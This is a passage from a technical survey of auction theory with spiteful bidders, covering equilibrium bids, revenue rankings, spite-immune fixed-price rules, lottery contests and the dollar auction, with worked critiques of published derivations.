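A then bids [(1 + e_A)/(2 + e_A)]v in a first-price auction and ((1 + e_A)v + e_A)/(1 + 2e_A) in a second-price auction. The conversion from true to expressed spite is the same in both formats. If B is selfish, the second-price formula reduces to (v + α_A)/(1 + α_A), the rule derived above.

Expressed spite equals true spite when the two bidders' weights are equal, and otherwise it exaggerates the difference between them. True weights of 0.3 and 0.1 become 0.39 and 0.08, while 0.9 and 0.1 become 8.1 and 0.01. In a first-price auction, this happens because the bidders can destroy different amounts of each other's profit. A mildly spiteful rival bids well below its value and would make a large profit if it won, so losing hurts it a lot, whereas a very spiteful rival bids close to its value and has little profit to lose.

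Sharma and Sandholm draw two main conclusions from these formulas. The first is that the bidder who values the item less can win. In their example of a first-price auction, A has a value of 0.9 and a spite weight of 0.1, while B has a value of 0.7 and a spite weight of 0.7. A bids 0.46 and B wins with a bid of 0.53.

They also conclude that the revenue ranking can reverse. The second-price auction usually earns more, and for weights of 0.3 and 0.1 they calculate revenue of 0.42 in the second-price auction and 0.37 in the first-price auction. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, they calculate 0.49 in the second-price auction and 0.63 in the first-price auction. They report that the first-price auction earns more whenever the weights differ greatly.

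### Why the revenue reversal is doubtful

The first-price formula gives bids that some bidders would want to change. Suppose A has a spite weight of 0.5 and B is selfish. The formula has A bid 2/3 of its value and B bid half its value. Values are at most 1, so B never bids more than 1/2. If A's value is 1, its bid of 2/3 leaves it a surplus of 1/3, but a bid just above 1/2 would also be certain to win and would leave it almost 1/2. A can gain by lowering its bid in this way whenever its value is above 3/4.

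The derivation does not account for this because it assumes that a slightly higher bid always beats a few more of the rival's possible values, which is false once A's bid exceeds B's highest bid. Sharma and Sandholm's paper places no restriction on the spite weights or values that would rule this case out. The problem also affects their example of misallocation, where A's bids never exceed 0.51, so B could safely bid less than 0.53.

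In equilibrium, both bidders must have the same highest bid. Capping A's bids at 1/2 would not produce an equilibrium, though. A would then bid exactly 1/2 for a quarter of its possible values, and a selfish bidder with a high value could beat all of those bids by bidding slightly more.

The revenue formula contains a related error. For weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A bids up to 0.90 and B only up to 0.50. The formula calculates A's chance of winning by dividing A's bid by B's highest bid, which gives a probability of about 1.8 when A's value is 1. A therefore appears to pay the seller an average of 0.54 per auction, even though its bids average only 0.45. Limiting probabilities to 1 while keeping the same bids lowers the first-price auction's revenue from 0.63 to about 0.50 and the other auction's from 0.49 to about 0.46. The first-price auction still earns more, but only if a very spiteful bidder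 keeps paying more than it needs to.

A better test is to solve the first-price auction with a common highest bid. Let x be the value at which the spiteful bidder would bid b, and y the value at which the selfish bidder would do so. Their first-order conditions are

- (x − b)y′ + α(y − b)y′ = y for the spiteful bidder;
- (y − b)x′ = x for the selfish bidder,

where x′ and y′ are the rates at which x and y rise with b. Both values must be 0 at a bid of 0 and 1 at the common highest bid. For weights of 1 and 0, a numerical solution gives a highest bid of about 0.61 and revenue of about 0.42. The second-price auction earns 11/24, or about 0.46, so the usual ranking holds. With spite weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the same method gives first-price revenue of about 0.41, far below the published 0.63.

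The second-price formula also fails at the lowest bids when both bidders are spiteful to different degrees. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, A never bids less than 0.47, but B bids only 0.01 if its value is 0. B is then certain to lose, and could raise A's price without risk by bidding anything up to 0.47. But if B bid 0.47 at many low values, A would sometimes want to bid less and let B overpay. The straight-line formula is therefore exact only if the weights are equal or one bidder is selfish. A selfish B doesn't care what A pays, so it has no reason to raise a losing bid.

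These objections don't change the conclusion about misallocation. The higher-value bidder always wins only if both bidders would bid the same amount whenever they had the same value. In a first-price auction, their common bidding rule β would then have to satisfy vβ′(v) = (1 + α)(v − β(v)) for two different α, which is impossible when bids are below values.

But the first-price auction misallocates less often than the second-price auction. In the numerical solution with weights of 1 and 0, the lower-value bidder wins about a tenth of the time, compared with a quarter in the second-price auction, and total value falls by less than 0.01 instead of 1/24. Each bidder earns a profit of about 0.12, with the spiteful one earning slightly more. Spite gives a bidder much less advantage over a selfish rival when the winner pays its own bid.

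Other work on unequal bidders also suggests that simple formulas are rare. *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (2016) explains that first-price auctions become hard to solve once bidders' values come from different distributions. These auctions generally have no closed-form equilibrium and are inefficient, and the difficulties begin with two selfish bidders whose values range from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 2. *Non-Asymptotic Mean-Field Games* (2014) gives each bidder its own spite weight and derives a differential equation for the bids.

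In Sharma and Sandholm's simulations, bidders repeatedly adjusted their expressed spite and quickly reached the predicted values. But each adjustment used the formula for expressed spite, so the simulations could not have revealed an error in it. The conference's online record for their paper contains no correction, and Aradhye and colleagues repeated the claim about the revenue ranking in December 2025.

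The closest thing to a correction is Chen and Kempe's (2012) *Bayesian Auctions with Friends and Foes*, which revises their own 2009 paper because the original "contained a fatal error". In the 2009 version, they claimed to cover any pattern of friendship and hostility among bidders with uniform values. The revised equations include the condition that a higher bid can take the item from a rival only if the rival sometimes bids that much, which is missing from Sharma and Sandholm's derivation. Chen and Kempe don't explain what the error was, but they say that the correct results are much weaker.

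The revised paper still has a similar problem. One theorem applies to an altruistic bidder, who gains half a unit of utility for each unit of the other bidder's surplus, and a selfish one. In the theorem, the altruistic bidder bids 0.4v and the selfish bidder bids 0.5v, where v is the bidder's own value. A selfish bidder with a value of 1 would then bid 0.5, even though its rival never bids more than 0.4. The theorem's assumptions guarantee that the selfish bidder has the higher maximum bid, but they don't rule out that it bids more than it needs to win.

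### Unequal spite when values are known

If A values the item at 5, B values it at 10, both know these values, and both have α = 0.1, a first-price auction can end at any price from about 5.5 to 9.5. A is indifferent between winning and losing at the lower limit, and B is indifferent at the upper limit. Sharma and Sandholm call the choice of a price within this range a bargaining problem, because A wants B to pay more and B wants to pay less.

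Each bidder's spite affects a different price limit. The weaker bidder's spite raises the lowest possible price, because it is less willing to let the stronger bidder buy at a low price. The stronger bidder's spite lowers the highest possible price, because it is more willing to make the weaker bidder win at a loss. If A has α = 1 and B is selfish, the price can range from 7.5 to 10. If A is selfish and B has α = 1, it can range from 5 to 7.5. The stronger bidder can therefore pay less when only it is spiteful than when only its rival is.

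Neither case leads to misallocation. As long as neither bidder cares more about its rival's surplus than its own, the weaker bidder's limit can't exceed the stronger one's, so B still wins. Unequal spite leads to the wrong winner in the earlier auctions because the spiteful bidder has to choose a bid without knowing its rival's value. With three or more bidders, knowing the values protects less against misallocation because, as Chen and Kempe note, different equilibria can have different winners.

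The bargaining problem can remain even when there is some uncertainty about values. Sharma and Sandholm give an example in which two bidders, both with α = 0.1, each have a value of 50, 100 or 200. Their values are never equal, so a bidder with 50 knows that it has the lower value, and a bidder with 200 knows that it has the higher. In equilibrium, bidders bid practically the same amount whatever their values, and ties go to the bidder with the higher value. This common bid can be anywhere from about 59 to 89.

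### Friends, foes and bidders one doesn't care about

A bidder may also be spiteful towards one rival and indifferent to another. Chen and Kempe's most reliable results concern bidders who each resent exactly d rivals, all with the same weight α, and are indifferent to the rest. Although they resent different rivals, the bidders can all use the same bidding rule, which avoids the problem of unequal highest bids.

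With n bidders and uniform values, the first-price equilibrium bid is

v(1 − 1/(n + αd)).

With four bidders and α = 0.6, each bids 0.75v when it resents nobody, about 0.78v when it resents one rival, and about 0.83v when it resents all three. Only the product αd matters, so resenting one rival with a weight of 0.6 has the same effect as resenting all three with a weight of 0.2. A bidder who narrowly outbids its strongest rival doesn't know who that rival is, and if it resents only one of the three, there is a one-in-three chance that this rival is the one it resents.

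The same averaging applies in a second-price auction, where αd/(n − 1) replaces α in the usual formula. Chen and Kempe find that the second-price auction raises more revenue than the first-price auction when bidders have only enemies and neutral rivals, if values are uniformly distributed. The ranking reverses when bidders have only friends and neutral rivals. In a second-price auction, bidders with friends bid below their values to keep the price low in case a friend wins.

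An open auction lets a bidder target a rival it resents more precisely than a sealed-bid auction does. Sharma and Sandholm propose that a bidder in an English auction stay in until the price exceeds both its own value and the most it would bid against any remaining rival in a two-bidder auction. Suppose A has a value of 0.4, resents B with α = 1, and doesn't care about C, and both rivals are selfish. A stays in up to a price of 0.7 as long as B does, but if B drops out at 0.5, A leaves immediately. In a sealed-bid auction, A would have to choose one bid against both rivals and might force up the price for C by mistake.

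Ettinger (2010), in *Bidding among Friends and Enemies with Symmetric Information*, makes a similar comparison for losers who care about the price the winner pays rather than the winner's surplus. Bidders in the model know each other's values. If a loser's feelings about the price don't depend on who wins, they affect the outcome of second-price auctions but not first-price ones. If they do depend on who wins, they affect the outcome of both, and Ettinger finds that the second-price auction magnifies the effects.

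## Auction rules designed for spiteful bidders

A seller can design an auction rule for spiteful bidders instead of using a standard format. The seller can aim either to earn as much as possible from their spite or to leave them no way of harming one another. These two aims lead to very different rules.

### The revenue-maximising auction

Myerson (1981), in *Optimal Auction Design*, worked out which auction earns the most from selfish bidders. In this auction, the bidder with the highest virtual value wins if that virtual value is positive. A bidder's virtual value is their value minus an allowance for the profit the seller must leave to bidders with higher values. When values are evenly spread between 0 and 1, a bidder with value v has an allowance of 1 − v and a virtual value of 2v − 1. With two such bidders, the best auction is a second-price auction with a reserve price of 1/2, which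 earns 5/12 on average, or about 0.417.

Tang and Sandholm generalise this auction to spiteful bidders who all have the same α towards every rival. In their model, a loser may also have to pay. A loser who pays 1 has a surplus of −1, which raises a spiteful rival's utility by α.

Their revenue-equivalence theorem is easiest to understand with two bidders and α below 1. When a bidder's value rises slightly, its expected utility rises in proportion to its chance of winning, because nothing else in its utility depends on its own value. The rule for who wins therefore determines each bidder's expected utility, up to a starting level, which is the expected utility of a bidder with a value of 0. Each unit of surplus adds 1 to its owner's utility and subtracts α from the rival's, so the two utilities add up to 1 − α times the bidders' joint surplus. The joint surplus is the value created minus the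 seller's revenue, so two auctions with the same winners and the same starting level earn the same expected revenue.

If two auctions choose the same winners but give a zero-value bidder different expected utilities, the one that leaves that bidder worse off earns more. With α = 0.5, the rival in a first-price auction pays 0.6 of its value and keeps 0.2 on average, so a zero-value bidder has an expected utility of −0.1. In a second-price auction, the zero-value bidder bids 0.25 and the rival keeps 0.25 on average, which gives −0.125. The difference is 0.025 per bidder, or 0.05 for two. Dividing by 1 − α gives 0.1, which is the gap between the first-price revenue of 0.4 and the second-price revenue of 0.5. Tang and Sandholm offer a general template for comparing such auctions.

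To see who wins in the revenue-maximising auction, suppose the seller calls off the sale if either bidder refuses to take part, so that refusing gives a utility of zero. Leaving the winner one unit of utility now costs the seller more than one unit of money. The winner's gain costs the loser α, which the seller must make up for. That compensation costs the winner α², which the seller must also make up for, and so on. The total is 1 + α + α² + …, or 1/(1 − α), and the virtual value becomes

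v − (1 − v)/(1 − α).

With α = 0.5 this is 3v − 2, so the seller keeps the item unless somebody values it at more than 2/3.

This also explains why the seller sometimes pays losers. Suppose the values are 0.9 and 0.7. The stronger bidder could have won by reporting any value above 0.7, so it will report truthfully only if winning gives it a utility of 0.2. The seller therefore charges the winner 0.633 and pays the loser 0.133. The winner's surplus of 0.267 lowers the loser's utility by 0.133, which the payment offsets. The payment to the loser lowers the winner's utility by 0.067, leaving it with 0.2.

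Tang and Sandholm point out that a bidder's own report affects its payment, unlike in a second-price auction. If the stronger bidder reported 1 instead of 0.9, it would pay 0.6 and the loser would receive 0.2. The stronger bidder wouldn't benefit from exaggerating, because it would save 0.033 but lose the same amount of utility from its rival receiving an extra 0.067.

Tang and Sandholm also find that bidders pay when the seller keeps the item, because refusing to take part can be worse than paying. Suppose that if one bidder refuses, the seller offers the item to the other at a price of 2/3. The refuser then expects to lose 0.028 in utility. The seller can charge each bidder 0.056 to take part, whether or not it sells the item, because each bidder's pleasure at the other's payment offsets half the loss from its own. In the example above, the loser would still receive 0.078 after paying this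 fee.

The seller earns far more by making a harsher threat, which is to give the item to the rival for free if a bidder refuses to pay the fee. A bidder who refuses then expects a utility of −0.25, so each bidder will pay a fee of 0.5. Average revenue is about 1.30, more than the item could be worth to anyone. A second-price auction without a reserve price earns 0.5 at the same α, even though a bidder who stays away also lets its rival have the item for free.

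### Revenue without a sale

Chen and Micali (2016), in *Auction Revenue in the General Spiteful-Utility Model*, show that revenue has no upper limit if the seller can threaten to pay a bidder's rival. Their model lets each bidder have a different spite weight, between 0 and 1, towards each rival. The seller only needs to know a positive lower bound on one particular bidder's weight towards one particular rival.

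Suppose the seller wants to collect at least 100 from two bidders, A and B, and knows that A's spite weight towards B is at least 0.1. Each bidder chooses whether to take part.

- If both take part, A pays 101 and B receives 0.5.
- If only B takes part, B receives 1,020 and A pays nothing.
- If only A takes part, A receives 1 and B receives nothing.

If B takes part, staying out lowers A's utility by at least a tenth of 1,020, or 102, while taking part lowers it by at most 101.5, even if α = 1. A also does better by taking part if B stays out, and B always does better by taking part. The seller therefore collects 100.5 and never sells the item. Replacing 101 and 1,020 with larger amounts raises the revenue without limit.

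Chen and Micali acknowledge that never selling is no advantage in itself, and that the threat has to be credible. A must believe that the seller has 1,020 and would hand it over. The result also requires the weighted formula to hold for any sum, however large. A firm may well spend 1 to deny a competitor 10 but not be willing to spend a million to deny it ten million. Bidders can refuse to take part and pay nothing, as is usual in auctions, but this offers little protection to a spiteful bidder, because the seller can punish it by enriching its rival.

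### How little a second-price auction can earn

Chen and Micali also ask how much an ordinary second-price auction is guaranteed to earn when the seller knows nothing about the bidders' spite. They first assume that bidders know one another's values and spite weights. They rule out only dominated bids, meaning bids for which some other bid never does worse and sometimes does better, and don't assume an equilibrium.

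Without an equilibrium, spite can lower bids, because a bidder might prefer to let a rival overpay. A bidder with value v would rather win than lose to a rival with value w at any price below

(v + αw)/(1 + α).

Losing is most attractive to a bidder when the rival who wins has the lowest value. The bidder's lowest undominated bid is therefore the one this formula gives for its lowest-value rival.

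For two bidders with values of 5 and 10 and α = 0.1, these minimum bids are about 5.5 and 9.5. They are also the lowest and highest equilibrium prices in Sharma and Sandholm's bargaining problem. The auction is guaranteed to earn at least about 5.5, compared with 5 from selfish bidders. With three or more bidders, the guarantee can be lower than the selfish revenue, but it is never less than half the second-highest value. For example, if the values are 0, 10 and 10 and α = 1, the guarantee is 5, while selfish bidders would pay 10.

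The guarantee rises if bidders also expect their rivals to avoid dominated bids. In the two-bidder example, the weaker bidder then knows that the stronger one will bid at least 9.5, so it can safely raise its own bid to that level. Even as the level of spite, α, approaches zero, this guaranteed price approaches 10, twice the 5 that selfish bidders would pay. However, this requires the weaker bidder to be confident about its rival's value and reasoning.

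Chen and Micali then consider bidders who know only the average of each rival's value. For nine bidders with values spread evenly between 0 and 100 and α = 0.5, the guaranteed revenue is 70, compared with 80 from selfish bidders. In the symmetric equilibrium, the same spiteful bidders would pay 85. The guarantee of 70 allows for bidders who expect their rivals to bid foolishly, so the seller can use it to see how much it might lose by ignoring spite.

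### Fixed prices in a fixed order

Aradhye and colleagues pursue the other aim, prompted by complaints about spiteful bidding in spectrum auctions. Their bidders have lexicographic spite. A set of bids is a spite-free Nash equilibrium if no bidder can change its bid to raise its own surplus, or to lower a rival's surplus without changing its own or raising anyone else's. They look for auction rules that make truthful bidding such an equilibrium whatever the bidders' values. They also require individual rationality, so a truthful bidder never ends up with a negative surplus.

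They prove that only one kind of rule satisfies both conditions. The seller ranks the bidders in advance and sets a fixed price for each, then offers the item to each bidder in turn at that bidder's price until one accepts. If the bidders submit sealed bids, the seller uses each bid to decide whether that bidder would have accepted.

Such a rule is immune to spiteful bidding because a bidder can't affect anyone above it on the list, and can take the item from someone below only by paying a price it has already found too high.

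Proving that no other rule works is harder. Suppose a winner would pay 5 if a losing rival reported 3, but 6 if the loser reported 4. The loser pays nothing in either case, so a spiteful loser with a value of 3 would report 4. The winner's price therefore can't depend on a loser's report. It can't depend on the winner's own report either, because the winner would choose whichever winning report gave it the lowest price. So each bidder must have one fixed price that it pays whenever it wins.

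The argument so far covers a change in only one report. If several reports change, other bidders may win along the way, and the original winner might face a different price when it wins again. Aradhye and colleagues change the reports one bidder at a time and track whose surplus changes at each step. They show that if the winner's price were different at the end, some bidder along the way could have reduced another's surplus without affecting its own.

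The ranking follows from a similar argument. Who wins can depend only on which bidders are willing to pay their prices. The bidder who wins when all are willing ranks first, the one who wins when only that bidder is unwilling ranks second, and so on. The definition of spite-free equilibrium allows a bidder to harm one rival while helping another, but the proof shows that this cannot happen under any individually rational rule that meets the definition.

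It follows that an anonymous rule, one that treats all bidders alike, can never sell the item, because any ranking with usable prices favours somebody. A rule that must never give the item to a bidder who bids less than another cannot sell it either, because with fixed prices the first bidder in the ranking can buy the item even when someone lower down values it more. Aradhye and colleagues count a rule that never sells as efficient because it never picks the wrong winner, but such a rule wastes the item's whole value. If efficiency means that the item goes to the bidder who values it most, none of these rules is efficient.

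### What fixed prices cost

For two selfish bidders with uniform values, the best prices can be found by starting with the last offer. The second bidder accepts a price of t with probability 1 − t, so the seller earns t(1 − t), which is largest at t = 1/2 and equals 1/4. The first offer then earns t(1 − t) if accepted and leaves the seller with the expected 1/4 if refused, for a total of

t(1 − t) + t/4.

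Expected revenue is highest at t = 5/8, where it equals 25/64, or about 0.39. A plain second-price auction with truthful bids earns 1/3. The best auction for selfish bidders earns 5/12, so fixed prices earn about 94% of that amount.

They waste more value than this figure shows. The item goes unsold 31% of the time, and 7% of the time the first bidder buys it even though the second values it more. The total value created is 0.54, compared with 0.67 if the higher-value bidder always won.

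Aradhye and colleagues show that each bidder added to the front of the list should face a price of (1 + t²)/2, where t is the next bidder's price. Starting from the last bidder, the prices are 1/2, 5/8, 0.695, and so on towards 1. The seller's expected revenue is the square of the first price in the list, so it also approaches 1, and the loss becomes negligible with very many bidders. But fixed prices lose their advantage over a plain second-price auction once there are three bidders, when fixed prices earn 0.48 and truthful second-price bidders pay 0.5. With ten bidders, the figures are 0.74 and 0.82.

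### Bidders who accept a loss to hurt a rival

Even with fixed prices, weighted spite can lead a bidder to pay more than the item is worth to it. Suppose the first bidder has α = 1 and the seller offers it the item at 5/8. If it refuses, its rival can buy at 1/2 and has an expected surplus of 1/8, which reduces the first bidder's expected utility by the same amount. The first bidder therefore buys whenever v − 5/8 > −1/8, or whenever its value v is above 1/2. With a value of 0.55, it loses 0.075 on the purchase to deny its rival an expected surplus of 0.125.

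For any α, the first bidder buys when its value is above 5/8 − α/8. The second bidder can't harm the first, because the first has already refused to buy and can no longer gain or lose anything. The table compares the harm a spiteful first bidder does to its rival with the harm one spiteful bidder does to a selfish rival in a second-price auction.

| Spite weight | First bidder buys above | Revenue, fixed prices | Rival's profit lost, fixed prices | Rival's profit lost, second-price auction |
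|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.625 | 0.391 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 0.613 | 0.395 | 2% | 17% |
| 0.5 | 0.563 | 0.414 | 10% | 56% |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.438 | 20% | 75% |

The theorem no longer holds, but fixed prices still prevent most of the harm. With fixed prices, a spiteful bidder can hurt its rival only by buying the item, whereas in a second-price auction it raises the price in many sales that the rival still wins. A seller could remove this opportunity too by choosing one bidder at random and offering the item only to that bidder, at a price of 1/2. The rivals would get nothing whether or not the bidder accepted, so spite wouldn't affect its decision at any α, but revenue would fall to 1/4.

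Aradhye and colleagues defend lexicographic spite by arguing that shareholders are usually unwilling to take a loss just to inflict a larger one on competitors. This is a reasonable argument against pure envy in a company with outside owners, but it is weaker when the spite has a commercial motive, because shareholders should accept a small loss in the auction if it prevents a larger loss in later sales. The argument also doesn't apply to private collectors, who have no shareholders.

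### Random checks on bids

The impossibility results apply only to deterministic rules. A seller could restore equal treatment by choosing the order of the offers at random, and the auction would remain immune to lexicographic spite because it is immune under every possible order. The item would still sometimes go to the wrong bidder.

Fiat, Karlin and colleagues (2012), in *Approaching Utopia*, had already proposed a rule that could come close to efficiency. It usually runs a second-price auction, but with a small probability δ it instead picks one bidder at random and checks its bid. For values between 0 and 1, the check amounts to drawing a random price in that range and selling the item to the bidder at that price if its bid is higher. A bidder with a value of 0.4 who bids 0.7 would have to buy at a loss whenever the price fell between the two. Its expected loss in a check is half the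 square of the overbid, or 0.045.

Even a tiny chance of a check deters lexicographic spite, because any false bid then reduces the bidder's expected surplus. The rule treats all bidders alike and, unless a check takes place, gives the item to the one who values it most. The seller can make checks as rare as they like. The rule avoids both impossibility results, provided that bidders judge a bid by its expected surplus before they know whether there will be a check.

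Weighted spite is much harder to deter. The cost of a small overbid grows with its square, whereas the possible harm to rivals grows in proportion to the overbid itself, so some overbidding always remains worthwhile. Fiat and colleagues guarantee each bidder at least 1 − δ times the surplus it would have had in a truthful second-price auction, minus a tolerance ε, only if all spite weights are below

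εδ / (8(1 − δ)²n³).

With two bidders, a check 10% of the time and a tolerance of 0.05, α must be below about 0.0001. Fiat and colleagues acknowledge that the weights must be extremely small, and they leave open whether another rule could work with larger ones. Their condition is a worst-case bound, but the checks also have little effect in an ordinary case. Against a truthful rival, a bidder with α = 1 and a value of 0.4 would bid 0.69 with these checks and 0.70 without them.

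### Several items

Fixed prices can fail when the seller has several different items, because a bidder may be indifferent between two of them but know which one its rival wants. Suppose items x and y each cost 5, and each bidder wants only one. A chooses first and values both at 5, while B values x at 5 and y at 7. If A takes x, B buys y and gains 2. If A takes y instead, A is no worse off and B gains nothing.

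Aradhye and colleagues prove that fixed prices remain immune to spite when the items are identical and each additional one is worth no more to a bidder than the one before. Each bidder in turn buys as many items as it wants at its own fixed price per item. Buying more than it wants would cost it money, and buying fewer would leave more for the others.

For items that differ, the paper suggests two safe but crude methods. The seller can divide the items into separate markets with one bidder in each, or sell everything as a single bundle. The paper doesn't fully describe the immune rules, but it shows that any such rule leaves little room for prices to vary. With two bidders and two items, for example, the price one bidder pays for a given item can take at most two values, depending on whether the other bidder gets the remaining item.

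## Auctions in which losers also pay

In most of the auctions discussed so far, losers paid nothing and the winner's payment went to the seller. In an all-pay auction, every bidder pays its own bid but only one gets the prize. Lobbying for a public contract, racing to develop a product and competing in an arms race all work this way. The bids are often staff time, laboratory work or weapons, so nobody receives what the loser spends. Spite can therefore waste resources even when both sides value the prize equally and either would be an efficient winner.

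### The lottery contest

The economist Gordon Tullock proposed a simple model of such contests in 1980. Two contestants spend x and y on a prize worth V to each of them, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. A spiteful contestant who spends x maximises its own expected profit minus α times its rival's:

xV/(x + y) − x − α[yV/(x + y) − y].

The two chances of winning add up to 1, so this equals

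(1 + α)xV/(x + y) − x + αy − αV.

The contestant has no control over the last two terms, so it behaves like a selfish one competing for a prize of (1 + α)V. An extra unit of spending costs 1 and brings an expected gain of (1 + α)Vy/(x + y)². These are equal at the best level of spending. In equilibrium both contestants spend the same amount, which gives

x = (1 + α)V/4.

For a prize of 100, selfish contestants spend 25 each and make an average profit of 25. Contestants with α = 1 spend 50 each, so their total spending equals the prize and their average profit is zero.

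Milchtaich and Zahojay (2023) point out in *Altruism and Spite in Tullock Contest* that caring about each other's costs does not change how much contestants spend. The contestants choose their spending simultaneously, so neither can make the other spend more. A contestant who only wanted its rival to waste money would therefore spend no more than a selfish one. Spite raises spending because winning denies the rival the prize.

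How much of the prize the contestants use up through their efforts depends on the cost of effort. If an effort of x costs x², contestants with α = 1 together use up half the prize, and selfish ones use up a quarter. Milchtaich and Zahojay also consider lobbyists who are unsure which of two officials will make the decision. Total spending on the two officials is again twice as high with α = 1 as with α = 0.

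If only one contestant is spiteful, with α = 1, the spiteful contestant spends 44.4 and the selfish one spends 22.2, by the same method. The spiteful contestant wins two-thirds of the time. Compared with a contest in which both are selfish, its average profit falls from 25 to 22.2, while its rival's falls from 25 to 11.1.

### Spending more than the prize is worth

Relative payoff also matters if successful behaviour spreads through imitation or reproduction. Suppose two contestants each spend 25 on a prize of 100, and one of them switches to 50. Its average profit falls from 25 to 16.7, but its rival's falls to 8.3, so the bigger spender looks more successful. Spending 50 each is the only outcome in which neither can get ahead of the other by changing its spending.

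Hehenkamp, Leininger and Possajennikov (2003), in *Evolutionary equilibrium in Tullock contests*, show that contestants whose behaviour is evolutionarily stable can together spend more than the prize is worth. Leininger (2019), in *Is it really Overdissipation?*, sets out their result for n contestants in a more general lottery, where spending is raised to a power r before the chances of winning are calculated. A higher r gives the bigger spender a larger advantage. For r up to n/(n − 1), selfish contestants spend a total of (n − 1)rV/n on a prize worth V, and evolutionarily stable ones spend rV.

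With r = 1, evolutionarily stable contestants together spend exactly the value of the prize, however many of them there are. Ten selfish contestants would spend 90% of it, so spite adds most to spending when there are few contestants. With r = 1.5, two evolutionarily stable contestants each spend 75 on a prize of 100 and lose 25 on average. Either could avoid this loss by spending nothing, but its rival would then make a profit of 25.

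Leininger questions whether this should count as spending too much. The evolutionarily stable contestants act as if they were maximising their own profit minus the average profit of the others, which corresponds to α = 1/(n − 1). Winning rather than losing is therefore worth nV/(n − 1) to each of them, or 2V when there are two, and their average total spending never exceeds that amount. Leininger argues that this is the true stake in nature, where whatever one animal wins is lost to the others. The argument also fits a political contest in which the losers pay for the winner's privilege through taxes. But when a government awards a contract that the losing firms don't finance, the competing firms together still spend more than the contract is worth.

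The imitation explanation also has a weakness. Sano (2009), in *Imitative Learning in Tullock Contests*, considers it implausible that contestants would copy behaviour that makes them worse off than staying out.

If the highest bid wins for certain, even two selfish contestants spend, between them, the prize's full value V on average. No predictable bid can be an equilibrium, because the rival would either bid slightly more or give up. Each contestant therefore picks a bid at random, with all bids between 0 and V equally likely. Leininger's result implies that spiteful contestants with α = 1 randomise between 0 and 2V instead. Each then spends V on average and wins half the time, for an average loss of V/2.

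### The dollar auction

Unlike these contests, the economist Martin Shubik's 1971 dollar auction lets players respond to each other's bids, so a player can also try to lure its rival into spending more. Two players take turns raising their bids for a dollar. The higher bidder gets the dollar, but both pay their final bids. A player who has bid 95 cents against a rival's dollar can stop and lose 95 cents, or bid $1.05 and lose only 5 cents if the rival gives up. The rival then faces a similar choice. In experiments, the dollar often sells for considerably more than a dollar.

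O'Neill proved in *International Escalation and the Dollar Auction* (1986) that selfish players who know each other's budgets need not escalate. Suppose the stake is 20, each player has a budget of 100, and bids are whole numbers. The players can't make threats or deals, and a player who is indifferent doesn't bid.

A selfish player will raise its bid by at most 19 to win 20. A bid of 100 always wins because the rival can't top it, so a player who has already bid 81 is willing to go to 100 if challenged. A rival who has bid 80 or less would have to raise its bid by at least 20 to reach 100 first, so it gives up. A bid of 81 is therefore as good as a bid of 100. By the same reasoning, 62 is as good as 81, and so are 43, 24 and 5. The first player opens with 5, the other doesn't bid, and the winner makes a profit of 15.

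In general, with amounts counted in bidding steps, the opening bid is 1 plus the remainder when the budget minus 1 is divided by the stake minus 1. In O'Neill's example, bids rise in steps of five cents and each player has $2.50, so the first player bids 60 cents. He concludes that the dollar auction exploits some irrationality in the players and is not a trap in itself.

### When the players are spiteful

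In *The Dollar Auction with Spiteful Players*, Waniek, Tran-Thanh and colleagues assume that both players may be spiteful and that each knows the other's spite weight, α. They call a player strongly spiteful if α is at least 1, and weakly spiteful if α is positive but below 1. A player will raise its bid by any amount less than (1 + α) times the prize's value if this secures the prize, because winning also denies the prize to its rival.

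The table gives the outcomes for a stake of 20 and budgets of 100. In the fourth row, the selfish player wrongly believes that its rival is selfish too.

| Players' spite weights | Final bids | Profits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 5 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 13 and 0 | 7 and 0 |
| 2 and 0, both known | 1 and 0 | 19 and 0 |
| 2 and 0, selfish player unsuspecting | 100 and 81 | −80 and −81 |
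| 2 and 2 | 100 and 80 | −80 and −80 |

Two strongly spiteful players, each with a budget of 100, bid for a prize worth 20. They outbid each other by 1 until one of them reaches 80, the budget minus the value of the prize. The other then bids 100, so together they spend nine times what the prize is worth. The second player doesn't bid 81 because its rival would then bid 100 and finish with the smaller loss.

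Each player's utility from this outcome is (α − 1) × 80. With α = 2 this is positive, because each enjoys the other's loss more than it minds its own. With α = 1 it is zero, and the players could get the same utility at much lower cost. An opening bid of 20 would leave both with no profit, and the other player would accept it under Waniek and colleagues' own stopping condition. They also assume that an indifferent player prefers the lower final bid, which favours this outcome. They state in their theorem that ruinous bidding is optimal for every α from 1 upwards, but players with α = 1, whose objective is exactly relative payoff, have no need to escalate.

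A weakly spiteful player usually does best to stay out against a strongly spiteful one, who then buys the prize for 1. Staying out gives the weakly spiteful player a utility of −19α, while fighting to the end gives it −80(1 − α). With these budgets it fights only if α is above about 0.81. For any stake s and budget b, it fights if

b < (s − α)/(1 − α).

Being known as strongly spiteful is therefore profitable against most weakly spiteful players but disastrous against another strongly spiteful one.

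Two weakly spiteful players normally behave much like selfish ones, but the opening bid needed to deter a challenge can exceed the value of the prize. With α = 0.5 and budgets of 110 instead of 100, the first player would have to bid 23, so neither player bids and nobody gets the prize.

Waniek and colleagues also consider auctions that start with bids already placed, such as an arms race that a new government inherits. Suppose the stake is 20, each side has a budget of 100, and the previous government has spent 30 while the rival has spent 60. If both sides have α = 1, the new government stops, because it has lost 30 but its rival has lost 40 even after winning the stake. If both have α = 2, it continues, because the rival hasn't yet lost enough to satisfy it.

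### An unsuspecting opponent

An earlier paper, *Spiteful Bidding in the Dollar Auction* (Waniek, Nieścieruk and colleagues, 2015), studies a selfish player who follows O'Neill's strategy without suspecting that its rival is spiteful. The selfish player opens with 5, expecting to win, and a strongly spiteful rival bids 6. By O'Neill's reasoning, a bid of 24 should now end the auction, so the selfish player raises by 19 to win 20. The rival bids 25, and the pattern repeats as the selfish player bids 43, 62 and 81. The rival then bids 100 and takes the prize. The selfish player loses 81, although each raise looked profitable.

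Less spiteful rivals do less damage. A rival with α between 0.2 and 1 answers the opening bid of 5 with 24, and the selfish player gives up. The rival loses 4 on the purchase, but the selfish player loses 5 instead of making 15. A rival prefers the long fight only if its α is above 1. At α = 1 it is indifferent, because it finishes 1 ahead of the selfish player either way. If the rival moves first, the threshold rises to about 1.17, because below that it would rather open with 5 and keep the profit of 15.

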